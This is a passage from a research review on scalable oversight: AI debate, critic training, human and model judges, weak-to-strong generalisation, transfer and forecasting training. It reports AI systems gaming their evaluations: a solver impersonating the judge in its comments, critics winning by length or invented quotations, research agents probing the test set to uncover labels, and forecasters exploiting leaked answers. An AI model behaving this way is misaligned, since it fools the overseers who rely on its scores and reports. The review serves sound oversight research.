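Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. Many use questions about a story that only the debaters can read. Short debates did not help in 2022, but Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge could see all the evidence. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge had not seen.

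Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, because a program could check each answer. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

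| Debating model | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from no effect. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In those three pairings, debate reduced the false-pass rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, which would be a considerable improvement in a training signal. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

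Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer who only needs a label could stop after one critique.

### Training with a critic

These experiments left the models unchanged, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if it voted for the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key as the reward in a separate run for comparison, and otherwise only to measure accuracy.

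| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the weak judge and the answer key. The absolute gain was only 2.1 points, but the critic mattered more later in training. Without it, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This is valuable when developers have no answer key, because they cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and they should stop training.

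The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. This limit also makes subtle mistakes harder to explain. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution losing, so it learned to raise trivial objections instead. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations.

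At about the same time, Wells and colleagues also found that training against a critic made solutions more accurate and that the critic learned to deceive the judge. Debate training can therefore improve the solver even when the critic is dishonest, at least in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

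### Human judges

People might be better judges than small language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

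Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so a single judge's decision would still be a very noisy label.

Two ways of combining or selecting judgements did better. When the researchers pooled several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a larger sample that included people from the group experiments, 61.3% of individual judgements were right after the debate, but 74.0% were right among people who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. A developer could train on only the confident judgements, but would have to discard many judgements to do so.

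Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave Sonnet a belief in advance, its accuracy fell after debate from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if it was correct. Sonnet's results fit Askell's 2018 suggestion that debate might make good judges better and poor judges worse.

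Debaters can also win by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, rely on faulty logic or exploit the influence of early information. Judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whichever suspect it accused. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

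Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so the average manipulative argument may be less effective than the ones they tested. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by reinforcing whatever convinces the judge. In a real debate both sides could learn these techniques, which might cancel some of the advantage, but the judge would then have to see past manipulation on both sides to find the evidence.

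Stronger models may also widen the gap between debaters and judges. Elasky et al. cite a 2025 study by Engels et al. that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for the same gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Arguments that neither side can check

In the example with a million facts, the opponent could always find the false claim. Suppose instead that an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can work out which. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but if it has to name the faulty step, it can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could produce such arguments with little effort and win.

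Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed debate rules that would protect the honest side. In 2023 they designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even if its opponent has vastly more. Their 2025 prover–estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments. A prover model divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model estimates how likely each one is to be true.

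The estimator can therefore express serious doubt about the conclusion without finding the error. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that every step is right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

The guarantee holds only if small changes in these estimates make little difference to the conclusion. A single long chain fails this condition. Raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the probability that the whole chain is correct from 37% to 90%, and few judges could tell which estimate was better. An argument that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes should be more stable, because it does not depend on every step.

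These are mathematical results about ideal players and a reliable judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could still win if the judge made systematic errors. Using a varied group of judges might reduce that risk.

### Combining correlated evidence

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps was valid only because the steps' errors were independent. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling can handle evidence whose errors are related. They worry most about the overall safety assessment, in which many favourable studies may depend on the same assumption.

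*SLMJury* (2026) shows in one experiment how shared errors weaken evidence. The best single model judge was right 89.55% of the time. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The best three-judge jury reached only 89.61%, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Splitting a question can hide this problem. A person using amplification might ask ten copies of a model to assess one study each. Every assessment could be accurate without revealing that the studies share an assumption. The person could add a question about shared assumptions, but ten studies form 1,013 groups of two or more, and checking only the 45 pairs would not be enough.

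For example, suppose two studies are each wrong half the time, independently of one another, and a third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three appear independent, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent.

In a debate, an opponent could point out a shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how much it weakens the conclusion, which isn't something the judge can look up. Bowkis and colleagues note that most debate protocols treat an argument as a series of deductions, so refuting one essential step decides the debate. A safety assessment instead has to weigh probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

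They also question whether the smaller tasks would be easy enough. One part of a safety assessment might be to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next system. Experts could disagree about this as much as about the whole assessment. Splitting the task still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do so in safety research.

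One suggestion is to reduce the amount of evidence people have to combine. An AI agent would read a large body of research and produce a few new studies that capture what it had learned. To score them, another agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone. People could examine a few studies much more carefully than hundreds, and would have fewer dependencies to trace. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and earn a high score.

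## Training where a signal exists and relying on transfer

Developers can train a model on tasks that people or programs can already score and rely on transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Amplification and debate instead try to create a signal for the difficult task itself. A student who learns algebra from a textbook with an answer key can later solve equations at work without one. Models also transfer some of what they learn, but how much depends on how the target task differs from the training tasks.

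### From easy tasks to hard ones

Hard questions make expensive and unreliable training data. Even people with a doctorate, or studying for one, get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to answer hard questions by training on easy ones. One comparison used science test questions from US school grades 3 to 5 as the easy set and from grade 8 as the hard set. Another used arithmetic word problems, with two or three steps in the easy ones and six to eleven in the hard ones.

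The researchers measured accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy ones ($E$), after training on hard ones ($H$) and with no training ($U$). They then calculated how much of the possible gain the easy questions had produced:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{E - U}{H - U}$$

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions has then recovered 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 0.8. Across four sets of questions and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this fraction was usually between 0.7 and 1. Some experiments only put eight or ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model, and that is far too few to teach it much science. Hase and colleagues think the examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has from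 pretraining. They also found that easy questions could be the better choice, because the same budget buys more of them and their labels contain fewer mistakes.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, relied on transfer in the reward model instead. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge might generalize better to harder problems than a solver. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used it to score a language model's attempts at problems from levels 4 and 5, for which the training included no answers.

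A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in this way solved 34.0% of 500 test problems from all levels. A model of the same size reached 31.4% after supervised training on solutions from every level, including the hard ones. Using the reward model to select among 1,024 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model gave 52.5% accuracy. This is encouraging for fields with many unsolved problems, because the method needs only the questions. However, the experiments on over-optimisation showed that a reward model is least reliable on attempts unlike those it was trained on, and solutions to much harder problems are likely to be unlike them. MATH's hardest problems are still school competition problems, and the base model had probably been trained on many similar ones.

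Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, doubted that school grades and step counts measure what is difficult for a model. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty $\beta$ of each question and the ability $\theta$ of each test-taker from who got what right:

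$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the opponent. Most correlations between the resulting difficulties and human measures were close to zero. The strongest, with answer length in MATH, was 0.56.

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten difficulty levels of equal size, trained models on one level and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring levels and weakened as the distance grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Training on the hardest questions could also lower scores on easy ones.

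The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared training on easy questions with no training. If hard questions raise accuracy by 1 point and easy ones by 0.8, the easy questions recover 80% of the gap between no training and hard training, but the gain is still small. Kordi and colleagues also trained on little data, about 117 questions per level for one benchmark, and used only supervised fine-tuning.

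Transfer seems to depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 small problems that can be drawn as graphs, which are sets of points and links. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on larger problems, and GRPO worked best. Models were worse at applying a procedure when the same kind of problem came in a different representation. Larger problems of this sort mainly need more steps of a known procedure, but a hard research question may need an idea that none of the easier questions required.

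### From a weak supervisor to a stronger model

People may eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. For each task, they trained three models:

1. A small model learned the task from correct labels. Its accuracy on new examples is the weak performance, $P_{\text{weak}}$, and its predictions on examples set aside for the purpose are the weak labels.
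2. A large model, called the student, learned the task from the weak labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is $P_{\text{student}}$.
3. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels. Its accuracy, $P_{\text{ceiling}}$, is an estimate of the best the student could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

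If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best-known improvement in the study |
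|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | More than 20%, and often over half for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points more after the student first read the responses without the preferences |

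A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and the supervisor's weak labels mostly show it which task to do. Students also had trouble reproducing the supervisor's mistakes, and larger students agreed with those mistakes less. But with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could find it only by using the correct labels.

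The large improvement on the language tasks came from adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. The term helped less when the two models were close in size, and no method worked on every task. The weakest results were on chatbot preferences, which most resemble the judgements developers need for open-ended work. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap is right 62% of the time.

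Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. No such examples exist for superhuman work, so superhuman ability may be harder to elicit. The researchers also did not use the resulting reward models for reinforcement learning, which would have tested whether a model could exploit the reward models' errors.

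In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how far people and AI agents could improve on these methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

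One of the agents' simpler methods keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit how the student already groups similar examples internally. It had a PGR of 0.75. The agents made faster progress when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

The figure of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their methods could fit the test set. Some agents also cheated by changing their prediction for a single question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they did not need the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

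Results on other data are better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding with only its settings adjusted. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the model's existing knowledge, but they also note that the agents' methods tend to depend on the particular data and models.

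The whole search also depended on a score computed from correct labels, so a developer could not run it on a task without them. The developer would have to choose a method on tasks with labels and again rely on transfer to the task without them.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Many mathematics problems come with answer keys, so developers have trained many models on them. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. Gains transferred more often in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained on worked solutions.

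To isolate the effect, the researchers trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding each correct final answer, and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives average scores on groups of four tests.

| Tests | Before training | Imitation of solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
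| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as programming, science and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all three groups, while imitation badly damaged the third. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which changes it less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues found that the model's word choices and internal activity did stay closer to the original's after reinforcement learning.

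Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to answer questions in the expected form. This could explain much of the jump on a planning test, where the starting model, which had only been pretrained, scored 10.7 and all the trained versions scored above 65. Without that test, reinforcement learning still raises the average score on the other three reasoning tests from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation raises it only to 37.5. That is reasonable evidence of real transfer from mathematics to other reasoning, at least in this model.

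All twelve tests can be scored for accuracy, so the experiment measures transfer between checkable tasks. It cannot show whether training on mathematics improves a model's judgement about which research question to pursue.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) looks at a task of that kind. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. This method, which the study calls a shadow evaluation, avoids both narrow tests with fixed answers and anonymous peer review, which is overstretched and inconsistent.

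The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both papers. This fits the view that agents learn best what developers can score, since a program can check much of the engineering. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The agents might also have failed because open-ended research is harder, rather than because they lacked a training signal for it. The study can't rule this out because it did not vary how the models were trained.

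### The bet on many environments

AI companies are relying on transfer in their main research bet, which Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They expect a model that learns to complete millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to develop general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an unclear task despite errors. On this view, it doesn't matter that models need far more practice than people, because a company pays for the training once and then uses the model billions of times. A model also wouldn't have to change its parameters to learn a new job. An employee may need six months to become useful, and a model might learn the same job if it could keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can take into account at once.

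Patel doubts that transfer is strong enough. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel asks how skill would carry over from office tasks to building a company if it does not carry over even from short to long work. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence because it concerns the length of the text, not the kind of skill. His stronger argument is that much of what a worker needs to know, such as how an organisation really operates and which mistakes matter there, can be learned only on the job and is missing from every training environment. He regards the outcome of the bet on transfer as an open empirical question.

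The philosopher Toby Ord holds an intermediate view, that uncheckable tasks follow a lower curve than checkable ones. Progress on checkable tasks would then overstate progress on the rest but still be relevant to it. The shadow evaluations tested two papers at one point in time, so their results fit both Ord's view and Patel's fear that transfer is weak. Repeating them with later models could help settle the matter. If Ord is right, agents should gradually begin to answer the research questions some time after mastering the engineering. If transfer is as weak as Patel fears, they should become better engineers but remain poor researchers.

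### Leike and Pfau on automated alignment research

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who co-wrote the weak-to-strong studies, thinks alignment research may not need very broad transfer. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he concedes that his team made little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning do not help with them.

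He proposes starting with the parts of the research that have a score, such as weak-to-strong training, and compensating for models' poor judgement elsewhere. Researchers could train models on examples of good research choices. They could also let agents try many ideas, including bad ones, then filter the findings and have the agents replicate the most interesting. The goal is only a model that people can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. People could still read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field. The model could then work on aligning systems more capable than itself.

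Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised three objections in a comment on the post. First, human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Second, fuzzy judgements occur throughout the work, so reviewers cannot check them separately. Even in a task as crisp as writing code, an agent decides what to plot and which patterns to report. Third, good judgement may transfer less well as models surpass people. Today a model can learn to explain a proof from the many explanations people have written, but no such examples will exist for work beyond human ability.

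Leike agreed that shared mistakes were a concern. He expected a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can correct such mistakes through their instructions to the models. He thought most of the small judgements matter little, though he called models' performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. He also replied that a human-level model needs little transfer to work beyond human ability, because alignment researchers can supply examples of the work it has to do.

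Pfau was not convinced that the human-level stage would stay understandable. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week will develop its own sense of what is worth trying, as experienced scientists do, and may be unable to explain it. People would then have to either follow judgements they cannot assess or give up much of the agent's speed. Pfau and Leike disagree largely about how long people will be able to recognise a bad research decision. Leike's plan works as long as they can, but models and people both have difficulty predicting other researchers' preferences, which suggests that this ability is already limited.

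### Why transfer is hard to confirm

All the benchmark experiments on transfer used target tasks with known correct answers. The researchers kept these answers out of training and used them afterwards to measure transfer. Nobody can calculate the supervision gap recovered or the PGR for a task without a signal, because every term in both formulas is a score on the target task.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of this problem from honesty research. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest. A possible training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because a program can score the predictions. The two tasks seem related, since a model that predicts well may have learned what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model may learn only how those tests turn out, and high training scores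 would not show which of these it had learned.

A similar ambiguity arises whenever people supply the labels. Burns and colleagues discuss the worry that a model will learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. Suppose people correctly label 1,000 easy questions. A model that gives the true answer and one that predicts the human answer would both score 100%. On harder questions that fool 65% of people, the second model would usually be wrong if it gave the most common human answer. Adding more easy questions would not distinguish the two models, because they disagree only where the labels are unreliable.

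Developers who measure how transfer declines as tasks become harder can extend the trend to the target only if they know how hard the target is for the model. Item response theory estimates difficulty from marked answers, which the target does not have, and Kordi and colleagues found that human impressions of difficulty are a poor substitute.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is a theory of generalisation that can predict when a skill will carry over, which does not yet exist. The other is a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps through debate or by splitting it into parts. Even a resource-intensive evaluation could be practical, because developers would train on the task that is easier to evaluate and need the evaluation only to check a sample of the model's work. But related evidence and biased judges would cause the same problems as they do when the evaluation supplies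 the training signal.

Researchers can test whether a training method transfers to tasks that are hard for its supervisors by using tasks whose answers they know but can withhold. For example, non-experts could supervise a model on work that only specialists can judge, and specialists could then measure how well the model did. Researchers could also test models on completed research projects that are too recent to appear in their training data. Success on either test would not show that the method works on tasks nobody can judge, because specialists can grade the first kind of task and people have already solved the second.

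## Signals from later outcomes, partial knowledge and consistency

The transfer experiments could measure success only because the researchers already knew the answers to the hard questions. When no program can score an attempt at the time and nobody can judge the whole answer, developers can sometimes still get a training signal by waiting for the answer to become known, asking several specialists who each know part of it, or comparing a model's answers with one another.

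### Training on settled forecasts

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would do better by always answering 0.5.

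The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, 0.9 scores 0.25 and 1 scores 0.30. A reward for picking the right outcome would be the same for all three forecasts.

Waiting for events would make training very slow, so developers use questions that are already settled but whose answers came too late to appear in the model's training data. The model receives only news from before a chosen date, and a program can score its forecast immediately.

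Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from the betting market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated by a language model. Training used each question only once, because a second pass would have taught the model the outcomes themselves. The test used 1,265 later questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February.

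| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but remained well behind the market. Its forecasts may still have contained information that the market's prices did not. In a simulation, betting on every question would have made a profit of $52 on $433, almost entirely from questions that the market priced close to even.

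Ordinary GRPO works badly with this reward. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.01 and 0, so the overconfident forecast does slightly better. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.81 and 1, so the overconfident forecast does much worse. The forecast of 0.9 is better on average, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The overconfident forecast therefore gets the +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

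In the 2025 study, a model trained with ordinary GRPO made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Dropping the division reduced this share to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes switched languages mid-answer or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) also warn in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on such scores can make a model's probabilities less reliable, even though honest probabilities should in theory score best.

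### Newer forecasters

Later studies report larger gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. Its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, while a related model seven times its size scored 0.211. The starting model was barely better than always predicting 0.5, so it had much room to improve. A separate language model with access to later news decided how each generated question had turned out, so this outcome signal still depends partly on a model's judgement.

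Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, asked for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 scored tasks. Some questions had many possible outcomes, and on the multi-outcome version of the Brier score their model improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771. They also confirmed that GRPO's division harms probabilities when there are more than two outcomes, though it hardly affects which outcome the model gives the highest probability.

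Questions with no fixed list of outcomes need a different reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and state its confidence. With a Brier-style reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Making a guess with a 10% chance of being right raised its average reward by only 0.01. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer increased that gain to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

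Claims that such models rival the best systems need careful interpretation. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search for its own evidence during training. The model scored 0.254, where lower is better, ahead of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But a constant forecast of 0.5 would have beaten them all with 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The test was hard because the researchers hid the market price from the models and excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, the results give little reason to think that any of the models could forecast these events well. Training made the model's probabilities more reliable and taught it to submit a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time.

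According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on questions about future events as of May 2026. Most claims that the two perform equally well were based on questions that were already settled.

### Leaked answers

A model can score well without forecasting if it can find the answer. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions their system had selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for these hints. Training after the hints were removed made it better.

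News searches can also reveal later outcomes. A site may update an article after its publication date, and a search engine may rank old articles higher because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly archives and excluded articles from the month before each question's outcome. Selecting questions that have already been settled can also reveal the answer. If a question asks whether a law will pass by December and is already settled in June, the law has almost certainly passed. Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions that were due to close before they collected the data.

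A less obvious leak can occur when training data is more recent than the test questions. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reported raising an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where a constant 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The training questions ran until December 2025, but the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so news supplied with a training question from the autumn could have revealed what happened in the spring. Mantic does not address this, so some of the gain may not be forecasting skill.

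Strict filters can leave a model reasoning from outdated information. Afifi and colleagues blocked market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had a language model reject anything else that might reveal the outcome. In one published example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected both pages the forecasting model tried to open, and the model went on reasoning about what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It forecast 20%, and because no meeting took place, the penalty was only 0.04.

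That score came from a test, so it didn't reinforce anything, but in training it would have rewarded reasoning that was two years out of date. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. Over thousands of questions, good reasoning should still score better on average.

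The surest protection is to train on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does this, and its agents improved over eight consecutive days of training. But the method needs questions whose answers become known quickly.

### The limit on horizons

Using settled questions removes the wait for outcomes, but there is still a limit on how far ahead the training forecasts can reach. If a model's data end in January and training takes place in October, no question can have a horizon longer than nine months. Afifi and colleagues used horizons of 7 to 90 days, and the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues used days to several weeks. To train on ten-year forecasts, a developer would need a model whose data excluded the past ten years, including most of what has been written about AI and much else that makes current models useful.

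It is therefore hard to test whether skill at forecasting the next month transfers to the next decade. Outcomes also show only what happened under the decision somebody took. A model could learn to predict inflation very accurately without learning what inflation would have been under a different policy, which is what a government choosing between policies needs to know.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

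Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such statements.

The method requires multiple-choice questions with $K$ options and a specialist for each option. For every question, a program picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, that option is correct; otherwise, it is ruled out. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

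A correct answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out, while a wrong one matches it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $\hat{q}$ is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and picks the ruled-out option 100 times. Then $\hat{q}$ is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The 100 visible errors imply about 300 in total, since each wrong answer had a one in three chance of being the ruled-out option.

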